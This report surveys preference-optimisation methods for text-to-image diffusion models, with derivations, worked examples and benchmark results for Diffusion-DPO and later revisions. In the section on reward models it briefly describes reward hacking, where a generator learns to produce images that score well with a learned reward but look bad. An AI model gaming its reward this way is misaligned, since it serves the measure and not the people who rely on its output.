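# Preference optimisation for text-to-image diffusion models: safe generation, style adaptation and personalisation

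## Diffusion models, fine-tuning and preference pairs

A text-to-image diffusion model generates an image from a written prompt by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. Preference optimisation trains such a model, after its main training, on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two images for the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Researchers developed the method for language models and began applying it to image models in 2023. They have since used it to make image generators safer, teach them a visual style, change how they depict particular cultures, and make them reproduce a specific subject. Some researchers claim that it reproduces subjects better than DreamBooth, a method built for that purpose, which fine-tunes a model on a few photographs of the subject.

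Diffusion models need further training because their main training teaches them to imitate a very large collection of captioned images, both good and bad. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual results: wrong object counts and colours, stereotypes, blur, and explicit or violent images that sometimes appear without anyone asking for them.

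### Training and generation

The standard training recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Take an image $x_0$ from the training set, pick a step $t$ at random between 1 and $T$ (they used $T = 1000$), and draw random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same size as the image. Then mix the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

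The number $\bar\alpha_t$ follows a fixed schedule from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, so $x_1$ is almost the clean image and $x_T$ is almost pure noise. Where $\bar\alpha_t = 0.25$, for example, the mixture holds the image at half strength and the noise at 0.87 of full strength. A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the mixture, the step number and the prompt $c$, and outputs a guess at the noise. The loss is the squared difference between the real noise and the guess, averaged over images, steps and noise draws:

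$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,c,\epsilon,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

This is the noise-prediction error, and nearly every method in the field is some rearrangement of it.

To generate an image, the model starts with pure noise. It predicts the noise, subtracts a scaled part of that prediction, adds back a little fresh noise, and repeats until step 1. The network cannot recover the exact noise from a badly corrupted image, so its best possible prediction is the average of all the noise that could have produced that image. This is why its first estimates of the picture are blurry. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes early steps as settling the overall structure and later ones as adding detail. The original procedure needs a thousand passes through the network for one image. Later samplers need far fewer,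 often around fifty.

Doing all this on full-size images takes a lot of computation. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) moved the procedure into a compressed space. A separate network, the autoencoder, shrinks each image to a small grid of numbers called a latent, and its decoder turns a finished latent back into an image in a single pass. In the later model SDXL, an image about 1,024 pixels on a side becomes a 128 by 128 grid. A text encoder processes the prompt, and cross-attention layers in the denoising network let each word influence each part of the image. The loss keeps the same form, with the latent in place of the image. Stable Diffusion is the best-known family of models built this way.

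### Why the error stands in for a likelihood

Preference methods for language models need to know how probable the model makes a given output. A language model supplies that number easily, since it assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) and one multiplies them. A diffusion model does not. Countless different noise paths could end in the same image, and the image's probability is the sum over all of them:

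$$p_\theta(x_0 \mid c) = \int p_\theta(x_0, x_1, \dots, x_T \mid c)\; dx_1 \cdots dx_T$$

Nobody can evaluate this integral exactly for a realistic image model. An alternative is to solve a differential equation, but Lai and colleagues note that this is also computationally intensive, and training would require doing it repeatedly.

The evidence lower bound (ELBO) is a computable lower bound on the log-likelihood, with one term per denoising step. Ho and colleagues showed that each term reduces to the noise-prediction error at that step, times a weight that depends only on the step. They then dropped the weights, which gives the simple loss above. Kingma and Gao (2023) later generalised this result in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, proving that all the commonly used diffusion losses equal a weighted integral of ELBOs over noise levels. A low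 noise-prediction error on an image therefore means a high lower bound on its likelihood.

The substitution is inexact. Dropping the weights reduces likelihood somewhat but improves the pictures. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, Ho and colleagues' model reached a bound of 3.70 bits per dimension when they trained it on the exact bound and 3.75 with the simple loss (lower is better). The simple loss improved its FID, a measure of distance from real images, from 13.51 to 3.17. The bound is also only a lower limit on likelihood, so raising the error on an image lowers that limit but does not prove that the likelihood fell. This matters for any method that tries to push a model away from rejected images. In practice, training also draws one step and one noise sample at a time, so each estimate is noisy.

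### Supervised fine-tuning and LoRA

The simplest way to change a trained model is supervised fine-tuning, which continues training with the ordinary loss on images of the desired kind. If a model is fine-tuned on watercolours, its outputs shift towards watercolours. But the loss doesn't use images that people rejected, so it gives the model no information about what to avoid.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, and memory becomes the bottleneck, because common optimisers store two running averages for each weight they train. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, avoids most of that cost. It freezes the original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction made from two thin matrices:

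$$W = W_0 + BA$$

The sizes in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) illustrate the saving. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096, which makes 65,536 trainable weights, or one for every 256 in the original layer. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reported 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters and a threefold cut in memory on the language model GPT-3, with no slowdown when the model runs. LoRA only determines which weights change during training, so it works with any loss, including the preference losses below.

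In this report, "personalisation" means teaching a model a particular subject. For example, a model fine-tuned on a few photographs of one dog can then draw that dog on a beach or in a spacesuit. The literature also uses the word for adapting a model to the tastes or limits of its user, which this report calls "user-specific" adaptation. Personalisation requires a few photographs of the subject, whereas user-specific adaptation requires some record of what the user likes or refuses.

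### Preference pairs and reward models

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, say that training on comparisons became common partly because people find it easier to say which of two outputs is better than to produce a perfect one. Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, count 584,747 image comparisons in the first version of Pick-a-Pic, made by 6,394 users of a web application while they generated images for themselves. The second version of the Human Preference Dataset contains 798,090 comparisons from 57 paid annotators.

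To learn from such choices one needs a rule that links them to a score. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952. It assumes that each image $x$ has a hidden score $r(c,x)$ for the prompt $c$, and that the probability of a person choosing $x^w$ over $x^l$ depends on the gap between their scores:

$$P(x^w \succ x^l \mid c) = \frac{e^{r(c,x^w)}}{e^{r(c,x^w)} + e^{r(c,x^l)}} = \sigma\big(r(c,x^w) - r(c,x^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

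If one image scores 2 and the other 1, the gap is 1, and $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, so the model predicts that people choose the first image 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction. The prediction is 50% when the scores are equal and 88% when the gap is 2.

The assumption of a single hidden score is strong, because no set of scores can represent the choices of a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Liu and colleagues consider it a critical limitation that current methods reduce varied and conflicting tastes to one reward. They consider this worse for images than for text, because judgements of images depend so much on style and cultural context.

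A reward model is a network that learns these scores. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(c,x^w) - r(c,x^l))$ over the collected pairs, which pushes the chosen image's score above the rejected one's. The generator then trains by reinforcement learning: it produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The full objective has a second term that works as a leash:

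$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(c,x)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x \mid c)\,\Vert\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c)\big)$$

Here $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the initial generator, and the KL divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from it. The KL penalty keeps the two models close because the reward model is reliable only on outputs similar to its training data. Without the penalty, the generator tends to produce images that score well but look bad, a failure known as reward hacking.

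This pipeline worked very well for language models. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (Liang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) cites InstructGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that followed instructions better than the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Image versions treat each denoising step as an action, but the reward arrives only once the picture is complete, so it is hard to tell how much each step contributed to the reward. They also need fresh samples from the current model at every update and several large networks in memory. Liu and colleagues describe the training as high in variance and unstable.

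### DPO for language models

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is Rafailov and colleagues' way of reaching the same objective without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. The argument is short. For any given reward, the objective above has a known best solution:

$$p^*(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\; p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c)\; e^{\,r(c,x)/\beta}$$

In words, take the reference model and multiply each output's probability by a factor that grows with its reward. $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible output, so nobody can compute it, and for years that made the formula useless in practice. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round to express the reward through the model:

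$$r(c,x) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x \mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The awkward term $\beta \log Z(c)$ is the same for both outputs, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that one can compute from the trained model, the reference model and the pairs. Write $h(x)$ for an output's log-ratio, which is the logarithm of its probability under the trained model minus the logarithm of its probability under the reference model. The loss is then

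$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h(x^w) - h(x^l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

At the start of training, the model being trained is identical to the reference, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training then makes the chosen output 7.4 times as likely as under the reference (a log-ratio of 2) and the rejected one a twentieth as likely (a log-ratio of −3), with β at 0.1 the quantity inside σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.47. The gradient raises the likelihood of the chosen output and lowers that of the rejected one, weighting each pair by how wrongly the model currently orders it. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting a language model can degenerate.

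The constant β controls how closely the trained model stays to the reference model. In the formula for the optimal solution, one extra point of reward multiplies an output's probability relative to the reference by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. According to Lai and colleagues, a small β allows large changes but reduces variety and raises the risk of unstable training, while a large β keeps the model close to where it began and limits the gain.

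Two features of the loss cause problems later. First, it depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so a model in which the chosen output became less likely (−1) and the rejected one much less likely (−6) gets exactly the same loss as the model in the example. Second, it requires a reference model, which takes up memory, and DPO works best when the pairs resemble what that model would produce. When they don't, Rafailov and colleagues advise supervised fine-tuning on the chosen outputs first, to bring the reference closer to the data.

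In their experiments, which used language models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO beat standard reinforcement learning at controlling the sentiment of text and matched or improved on it in summarisation and dialogue. Liu and colleagues point to later studies in which well-tuned reinforcement learning outperformed DPO on complex tasks, especially where the preference data differed from the model's own output. DPO's simplicity is therefore a safer argument for it than its performance. Applying DPO to diffusion models requires replacing the log-probabilities with something computable, and Diffusion-DPO uses noise-prediction errors.

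### The base models

Most of the experiments start from one of four models with public weights. Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out in October 2022 and version 2.1 that December. Their denoising networks are almost the same size, at 860 and 865 million parameters, but they use different text encoders. SDXL followed in July 2023, with 2.6 billion parameters and two text encoders used together (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023, *SDXL*). Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1, which has 12 billion parameters, in August 2024. It is a flow-matching model, a closely related type that predicts a direction of travel between noise and image, whereas the older models predict the noise.

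All four are older than the image generators that companies now deploy. Researchers keep using them because they are open and inexpensive to train, and because a fair comparison between a new method and an old one requires the same starting model. This leaves some doubt about whether the gains carry over to newer models. Liu and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion 3 had already been trained with Diffusion-DPO before its release, so a method that improves version 1.5, which had no such training, may improve version 3 less.

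### The measures

Asking people to judge images is slow, so most results rely on automatic scores. Papers such as *CFG-Ctrl* (2026) and *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (2026) still use several of the same scores. Many of these scores build on CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into lists of numbers so that a picture and its caption get similar lists.

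| Measure | What it computes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | How likely users of the Pick-a-Pic application would be to choose the image for its prompt | Tastes unlike those of these users; whether the image is harmful |
| HPS (Human Preference Score) | The same kind of prediction, from the Human Preference Dataset | Tastes unlike those of its annotators; whether the image is harmful |
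| Aesthetics score | How attractive people would rate the image, from the image alone | The prompt |
| CLIP text-image similarity | How close the image and the prompt lie in CLIP's space | Which colour goes with which object, counts, positions, realism |
| SigLIP text-image similarity | The same comparison with a newer model of CLIP's type | Probably much the same, since it also compares one summary of the image with one of the text |
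| DINO image similarity | How alike two images are, by the features of a network that learned from images without captions | The prompt; whether the output merely copies the reference photograph |
| FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) | How far a set of generated images lies from a set of real ones, in the features of an image classifier | The prompt; the quality of any single image |
| Model judge | A score or a choice from a vision-language model that receives the images and a question | Whatever the judging model itself fails to notice |

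Liu and colleagues collected figures on how often these scores agree with human choices, where chance agreement is 50%. On pairs from Pick-a-Pic, PickScore agreed 70.5% of the time, HPS v2 67.4%, CLIP similarity 60.8% and the Aesthetics score 56.8%. On the Human Preference Dataset, HPS v2 agreed 83.3% of the time and PickScore 79.8%. PickScore and HPS v2 each did better than the other on the source of its own training data. Training a generator on Pick-a-Pic pairs and then evaluating it with PickScore is therefore circular, and Liu and colleagues warn that this kind of circularity can inflate results. *Guidance Matters* (2026) reports that the preference scores also favour the saturated images produced by a high guidance scale, a setting that strengthens the prompt's influence during generation, so a gain in PickScore may partly reflect higher saturation.

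CLIP similarity is an even weaker test of quality. *WeGenBench* (2026) describes images in which the model swapped the colours of two subjects and the CLIP score stayed high, because the picture still contained every object and colour in the prompt. In *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), a test of cultural bias, image models edited pictures over five steps. Human quality ratings fell by 44.2% on average, while the CLIP score rose slightly. The correlation between the two was 0.42. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) leaves out CLIP and aesthetics scores because they measure what people prefer only indirectly.

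FID and CLIP scores both failed to reflect users' preference for SDXL, one of the base models, over earlier versions of Stable Diffusion. Podell and colleagues asked users to pick their favourite among images from four systems. SDXL with an extra refinement stage received 48.4% of the votes and SDXL alone 36.9%, compared with 7.9% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 6.7% for version 2.1.

Model judges can answer more specific questions than any of these, such as whether the dog in the picture is wearing the red hat. However, Liu and colleagues mention position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an image because of its place in the order. Repeating each comparison with the images swapped will catch this bias, but not a defect that the judge misses in both orders. Human ratings remain the better evidence for such defects.

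## Diffusion-DPO: training an image model on preferred and rejected images

Bram Wallace and colleagues published Diffusion-DPO in November 2023. It keeps the form of the DPO loss but compares whole denoising paths instead of finished images. The derivation then breaks each path into single steps, where the likelihood ratio becomes a difference between noise-prediction errors.

### Preferences over denoising paths

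A denoising path is the full sequence $x_{0:T} = (x_T, \dots, x_0)$ from pure noise to finished image. Unlike the probability of an image, the probability of one path is only a product, because each step depends on nothing but the previous step and the prompt:

$$p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c) = p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)$$

Diffusion-DPO therefore attaches the reward to paths. Write $R(c, x_{0:T})$ for the reward of a path, and let the KL penalty compare the trained model's paths with the reference model's paths. This penalty is never smaller than the penalty on finished images, so it holds the model at least as tightly. The best solution has the same form as in DPO for language models, and turning it round gives an implicit path reward:

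$$R(c, x_{0:T}) = \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{0:T} \mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$$

People compare images, though, and never see the paths. So the reward of an image is the average of $R$ over all the paths by which the model could have arrived at it. Put these averages into the Bradley-Terry model and $Z(c)$ cancels as before:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{paths}}\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(x^w_{0:T} \mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w_{0:T} \mid c)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(x^l_{0:T} \mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l_{0:T} \mid c)}\right]\right)\right]$$

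Training directly with this loss is impractical. The inner average runs over paths that end in one particular image from the dataset, and there is no practical way to make a sampler finish at a chosen image. The distribution of those paths also shifts with the weights during training, which makes the gradient estimates very noisy. Even with only one sampled path per image, a single pair requires 4,000 network passes (two images, two models and a thousand steps), and training has to hold half of them in memory to compute the gradient.

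### From paths to single steps

By Jensen's inequality, moving the average over paths outside the logarithm gives an upper bound on the loss. This holds because $-\log\sigma(u)$ is convex (it curves upwards), and the value of a convex function at an average is never more than the average of its values. For example, suppose two paths give $u = 0$ and $u = 2$. The loss at their average, $u = 1$, is 0.31, while the separate losses are 0.69 and 0.13, which average 0.41. With the average outside the logarithm, training can lower the bound using one path at a time.

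Next the path splits. Both models start from the same pure noise, so $p(x_T)$ cancels, and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

$$\log \frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{0:T} \mid c)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}$$

A sum over $T$ steps equals $T$ times the average over those steps, so applying Jensen's inequality again moves this average outside as well. Training then needs only one random step per pair, with a factor of $T$ to account for the other steps.

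The objective still requires a noisy image $x_t$ from one of the model's own denoising paths to the dataset image. Diffusion-DPO approximates this $x_t$ by adding noise to the dataset image in the ordinary way. Unlike the two uses of Jensen's inequality, this approximation gives no bound. It is reasonable to the extent that the model's denoising reverses the noising process.

What remains is the ratio for one step. Each denoising step is a Gaussian whose centre depends on the predicted noise. The two models use the same spread, so the log-ratio reduces to a difference of squared distances, and these are proportional to noise-prediction errors. Write $e_\theta^w = \lVert \epsilon^w - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^w, t, c)\rVert^2$ for the trained model's error on the chosen image, $e_{\mathrm{ref}}^w$ for the reference model's error on it, and use $l$ for the rejected image. The result, in the form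 given by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, is

$$L_{\text{Diffusion-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(-B\,\big[(e_\theta^w - e_{\mathrm{ref}}^w) - (e_\theta^l - e_{\mathrm{ref}}^l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

The effective weight $B$ is β times $T$ times a factor that can vary with the step, though researchers usually hold this factor constant. Each update takes a pair of images, picks a step, and adds noise to both images. It then runs both networks on each noisy image to get the four errors, and changes only the trained network.

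The same loss works for flow-matching models such as FLUX.1, with the predicted direction of travel in place of the predicted noise. *Linear-DPO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derives this version by first rewriting flow-matching generation as a random process, because its usual form is deterministic and has no step probabilities to compare.

### A worked example

Li and colleagues give 2,500 as an example of an effective weight, far above the β values usual for language models. The weight has to be large because the differences in error are tiny. Suppose the trained model starts with an error of 0.1200 on the chosen image and 0.1300 on the rejected one, averaged over the numbers in the latent. The table shows three ways training might change these errors.

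| Situation | Error on chosen image | Error on rejected image | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (identical to the reference) | 0.1200 | 0.1300 | 0.693 |
| Chosen falls, rejected rises | 0.1199 | 0.1301 | 0.474 |
| Both rise | 0.1202 | 0.1304 | 0.474 |
| Both fall | 0.1197 | 0.1299 | 0.474 |

If the chosen image's error falls by 0.0001 and the rejected image's rises by 0.0001, the square bracket in the loss equals −0.0002. Multiplying by −2,500 gives 0.5, so the loss falls to $-\log\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.474$. The bracket is also −0.0002 if the chosen image's error rises by 0.0002 and the rejected image's by 0.0004. The loss then falls by the same amount, even though the model has become worse at the chosen image.

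The gradient explains why this can easily happen. If $\Delta$ stands for the square bracket, it is

$$\nabla L = \mathbb{E}\big[\,B\,\sigma(B\Delta)\;\nabla\,(e_\theta^w - e_\theta^l)\,\big]$$

Each update thus combines a supervised fine-tuning step on the chosen image with an equally strong reversed step on the rejected image. No network can predict the noise exactly, so the error can fall only so far, but it can rise almost indefinitely. It is therefore easier to widen the gap by making the model worse at rejected images than by making it better at chosen ones.

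The common factor $B\,\sigma(B\Delta)$ also shrinks quickly, from 1,250 at the start to 944 after the change in the table and about 17 once $\Delta$ reaches −0.002. Li and colleagues argue that this rapid decline suits ranking tasks in language better than images, where fine detail needs many small updates. Their method replaces the sigmoid factor with a straight line and updates the reference model during training.

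### D3PO and Diffusion-KTO

*Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) appeared in the same month as Diffusion-DPO and reached single-step training by a different route. Its method, D3PO, treats denoising as a series of decisions, where the state is the current noisy image and the action is the slightly cleaner image that follows. D3PO replaces the reward for the whole path with an action value, the total reward expected from a given step onwards, which equals β times the log-ratio for that step.

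Diffusion-DPO trains on a fixed collection of images, often from other models, so it has to approximate the path that produced each one. In D3PO, the model generates two images for each prompt during training and a person picks one. The true path is therefore available, but every round needs new images and new judgements. Yang and colleagues did not train on whole paths because this would take too much memory. Even with LoRA, each of the 20 to 50 latents on a path takes about 6 gigabytes, so one path would need more than 100 gigabytes.

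Diffusion-KTO does without pairs. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, train on single images that people liked or disliked, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[U\left(w(x_0)\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)} - Q_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)\right)\right]$$

Here $w$ is 1 for a liked image and −1 for a disliked one, and $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the average gain over a batch of unrelated images, so a liked image has to gain more likelihood than images in general. The function $U$ turns gains into utility. Of the three shapes tested for $U$, the best was an S-shaped curve from Kahneman and Tversky's theory of how people weigh gains and losses.

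The experiment split up the pairs in the second version of Pick-a-Pic and counted an image as liked if anyone had ever preferred it, which gave 237,530 liked and 690,538 disliked images. In a user study on Stable Diffusion 1.5, people preferred images from the resulting model to those from the released Diffusion-DPO model. Its win rate over Diffusion-DPO on automatic scores ranged from 51.6% (HPS) to 78.4% (ImageReward, another reward model that predicts human preferences). Because the likes were derived from comparisons, the experiment provides little evidence of how well the method works with ordinary likes collected from the web, which are its main attraction.

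### Diffusion-SDPO: protecting the chosen image

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, tracked the model's errors on preferred and rejected images while they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO. Both errors rose, and the gap between them widened, as the loss is designed to make it do. In longer runs, the automatic scores rose at first, then levelled off or fell, and the images developed heavy saturation and odd textures.

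The cause is that the two images in a pair share a prompt and pass through the same weights. A change that would help with the rejected image often helps with the chosen one too, so pushing the model away from the first undoes some of its progress on the second. To see how much pushing is safe, let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two errors and let λ scale the rejected image's part of the update. For a small step of size η, the chosen image's error changes by about

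$$-\,\eta\left(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - \lambda\, g_w \cdot g_l\right)$$

If $g_w \cdot g_l$ is zero or negative, the rejected image does no harm and λ can stay at 1. If it is positive, the error will not rise as long as λ is at most $\lVert g_w\rVert^2 / (g_w \cdot g_l)$. Computing these gradients over all the weights is slow. Fu and colleagues use the gradients at the network's output instead, which ordinary training produces anyway, and add a safety margin μ to cover the approximation:

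$$\lambda_{\text{safe}} = \frac{(1-\mu)\,\lVert g_w\rVert^2}{g_w \cdot g_l}, \quad \text{limited to the range from 0 to 1}$$

For example, if $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ is 1, $g_w \cdot g_l$ is 0.8 and μ is 0.9 (the setting used for Stable Diffusion 1.5), then λ is 0.125, and the rejected image's gradient is scaled to an eighth of its original size. With this rule, both errors fell during training, and the gap between them still grew.

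Each version was trained for 2,000 updates on Pick-a-Pic pairs. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the repaired version beat plain Diffusion-DPO on 66.1% of prompts by PickScore, 78.6% by HPS and 71.6% by ImageReward, but only 52.5% by CLIP similarity. On Ovis-U1, a 3.6-billion-parameter model that both generates and edits images, plain Diffusion-DPO raised HPS from 0.2986 to 0.2997, while the repaired version raised it to 0.3082. The rule added one second to updates that took 183 seconds. Using exact gradients over the weights increased the update time to 314 seconds and gave almost identical scores.

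Keeping λ constant from step to step still delivered more than half of the improvement in PickScore. This means much of the benefit comes simply from giving rejected images less weight. The guarantee holds only for small steps, and the evaluation used automatic scores but no human raters.

### DMPO: reversing the divergence

Another diagnosis concerns the target of the training. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, show that Diffusion-DPO approximately minimises the forward KL divergence from the ideal distribution to the model. Forward KL heavily penalises a model for missing anything that the ideal distribution contains, so a model that cannot match the ideal exactly spreads itself over everything. Reverse KL penalises a model for generating what the ideal distribution makes unlikely, and so favours concentrating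 on the best-supported outputs. Their method, DMPO, uses reverse KL. Let $u$ be the quantity inside σ in the Diffusion-DPO loss, and let $s = \sigma(u)$ be the probability that the model implies for people's actual choice. DMPO minimises

$$s\,\log\frac{s}{1-\alpha} + (1-s)\,\log\frac{1-s}{\alpha}$$

The constant α is small. The Diffusion-DPO loss keeps falling as $u$ grows, whereas this loss reaches its minimum at $u = \log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$, about 4.6 when α is 0.01, and rises for larger $u$.

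In a toy test, the preferred points formed two clusters holding 60% and 40% of the data. Diffusion-DPO scattered its samples fairly evenly, while DMPO concentrated on the larger cluster. The researchers present DMPO's result as precision, but if the clusters represented two groups of people with different tastes, it would also mean ignoring the smaller group.

DMPO had the highest PickScore in every comparison on real models. In a user study with 100 prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, people preferred its images to those of every other method. Its advantage over Diffusion-DPO was much smaller on stronger models. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the HPS prompts, ImageReward was 1.121 before training, 1.278 after Diffusion-DPO and 1.287 after DMPO.

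DMPO still depends only on the gap between the errors, so both can rise during training. Fu and colleagues found that the chosen image's error also rose under DMPO. They had no official code, so they wrote their own version, which reached an ImageReward of 0.317 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, about half the 0.635 reported in the original paper. Adding their safeguard raised the score to 0.706.

### Preference as guidance

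Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, leave the loss alone and change how the model generates. Classifier-free guidance is the standard way to make a diffusion model follow its prompt closely. At each step the network predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference. Preference-guided diffusion (PGD) does the same with the reference model and a model trained by Diffusion-DPO:

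$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

At $w = 1$ this is the Diffusion-DPO model. A larger $w$ amplifies what that model learned, so a short, gentle training run is enough, which makes overfitting less likely.

A second version, cPGD, drops the preference loss. It trains one copy of the model on chosen images and another on rejected images, both with the ordinary noise-prediction loss, and uses the difference between their predictions as the guidance. Neither copy is trained to increase an error, so the fault that Diffusion-SDPO identifies cannot arise during training. The guidance steers the model away from rejected images only during generation, when the user can adjust its strength.

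Jiang and colleagues averaged win rates against the base model over six automatic scores and two sets of prompts. On SDXL, the average was 65.2% for Diffusion-DPO, 70.3% for PGD and 70.8% for cPGD. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, PGD (63.7%) was no better than Diffusion-DPO (63.8%), and cPGD (68.8%) was slightly below Diffusion-KTO (69.9%). Scores rose as the guidance weight increased to about 6, then fell as the images became less natural.

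PGD doubles the time needed to generate an image, although the researchers trained a single model to imitate the combined cPGD predictions. A more serious concern is that automatic preference scores are biased towards strongly guided images. This bias makes human ratings especially useful, but the study doesn't include any.

### Weighting places, steps and directions

A label for a whole image doesn't show why that image won. One picture of a robot with the number 42 on its chest may beat another only because its digits are legible, yet Diffusion-DPO spreads the update evenly across the whole image, including the background, pose and lighting. *ToPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the frozen reference model to find the relevant parts without extra labels. It adds identical noise to both images at four denoising steps and measures how much the reference model's error differs between the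 two images at each location. Locations and steps with large differences receive more weight in the loss. Cross-attention maps, which link each word of the prompt to regions of the chosen image, then shift the weight towards differences that the prompt mentions.

In a blind study on SDXL with 16 participants and 300 prompts, ToPO won 63.3% of comparisons with Diffusion-DPO on overall preference and 65.3% on faithfulness to the prompt. On GenEval, which checks whether images contain the right objects, counts, colours and positions, ToPO averaged 0.617 and Diffusion-DPO 0.592. T2I-CompBench, a similar benchmark, showed no difference between the two methods.

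The evidence that the local weights cause the gain is weaker. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, training began from a supervised fine-tuned model with an ImageReward of 0.642. Full ToPO raised this to 0.812, but uniform weights reached 0.769. Lowering β from 2,000 to 1,000 gave 0.856, a difference as large as the one from the local weights. Each of these figures comes from a single run. The clearest sign of a real effect is the GenEval counting score, which was 0.497 with the proper weights, 0.442 with uniform weights and 0.438 when Xu and colleagues shuffled the weights at random.

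Wang and colleagues similarly criticise Diffusion-DPO for measuring errors the same way in every direction. Natural images occupy a thin, curved surface within the space of all possible latents. Moving along the surface turns one plausible image into another, while moving off it damages the image. They demonstrated the problem with a small diffusion model that had learned to generate points on a circle in 32-dimensional space. When they used Diffusion-DPO to train it to prefer the right half of the circle, the points moved to the right, but many ended up off the circle. Their method, APO, measures how sharply the reference model's prediction changes in each direction and restricts movement more where it changes fastest. Its average win rate against other preference methods was above 60%.

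### Where the revisions agree

The most common finding is that Diffusion-DPO can keep widening the gap between chosen and rejected images while the images themselves get worse. Fu and colleagues saw this in the errors, Wang and colleagues in points that left the circle, and Jiang and colleagues in a toy model that overfitted and lost whole clusters when trained for too long. ToPO and APO also criticise the loss for treating every part of the prediction alike, and both use the reference model to correct this.

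Researchers agree less about how Diffusion-DPO affects the variety of a model's outputs. The argument for DMPO is that Diffusion-DPO spreads outputs too widely, while Jiang, Wang and their colleagues report that it reduces diversity. Both could be true at different stages, since diversity collapsed late in training in Jiang's experiment.

Three of the papers also report ImageReward scores that allow a comparison with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen images alone. The Diffusion-SDPO and DMPO scores use the HPS prompts, and the ToPO scores use Pick-a-Pic prompts.

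| Base model | Revision in the paper | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Diffusion-DPO | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Diffusion-SDPO | −0.047 | 0.662 | 0.171 | 0.621 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DMPO | −0.118 | 0.561 | 0.127 | 0.635 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | ToPO | 0.074 | 0.642 | 0.250 | 0.812 |
| SDXL | Diffusion-SDPO | 0.905 | 0.853 | 1.016 | 1.033 |
| SDXL | DMPO | 0.675 | 0.700 | 0.961 | 1.017 |
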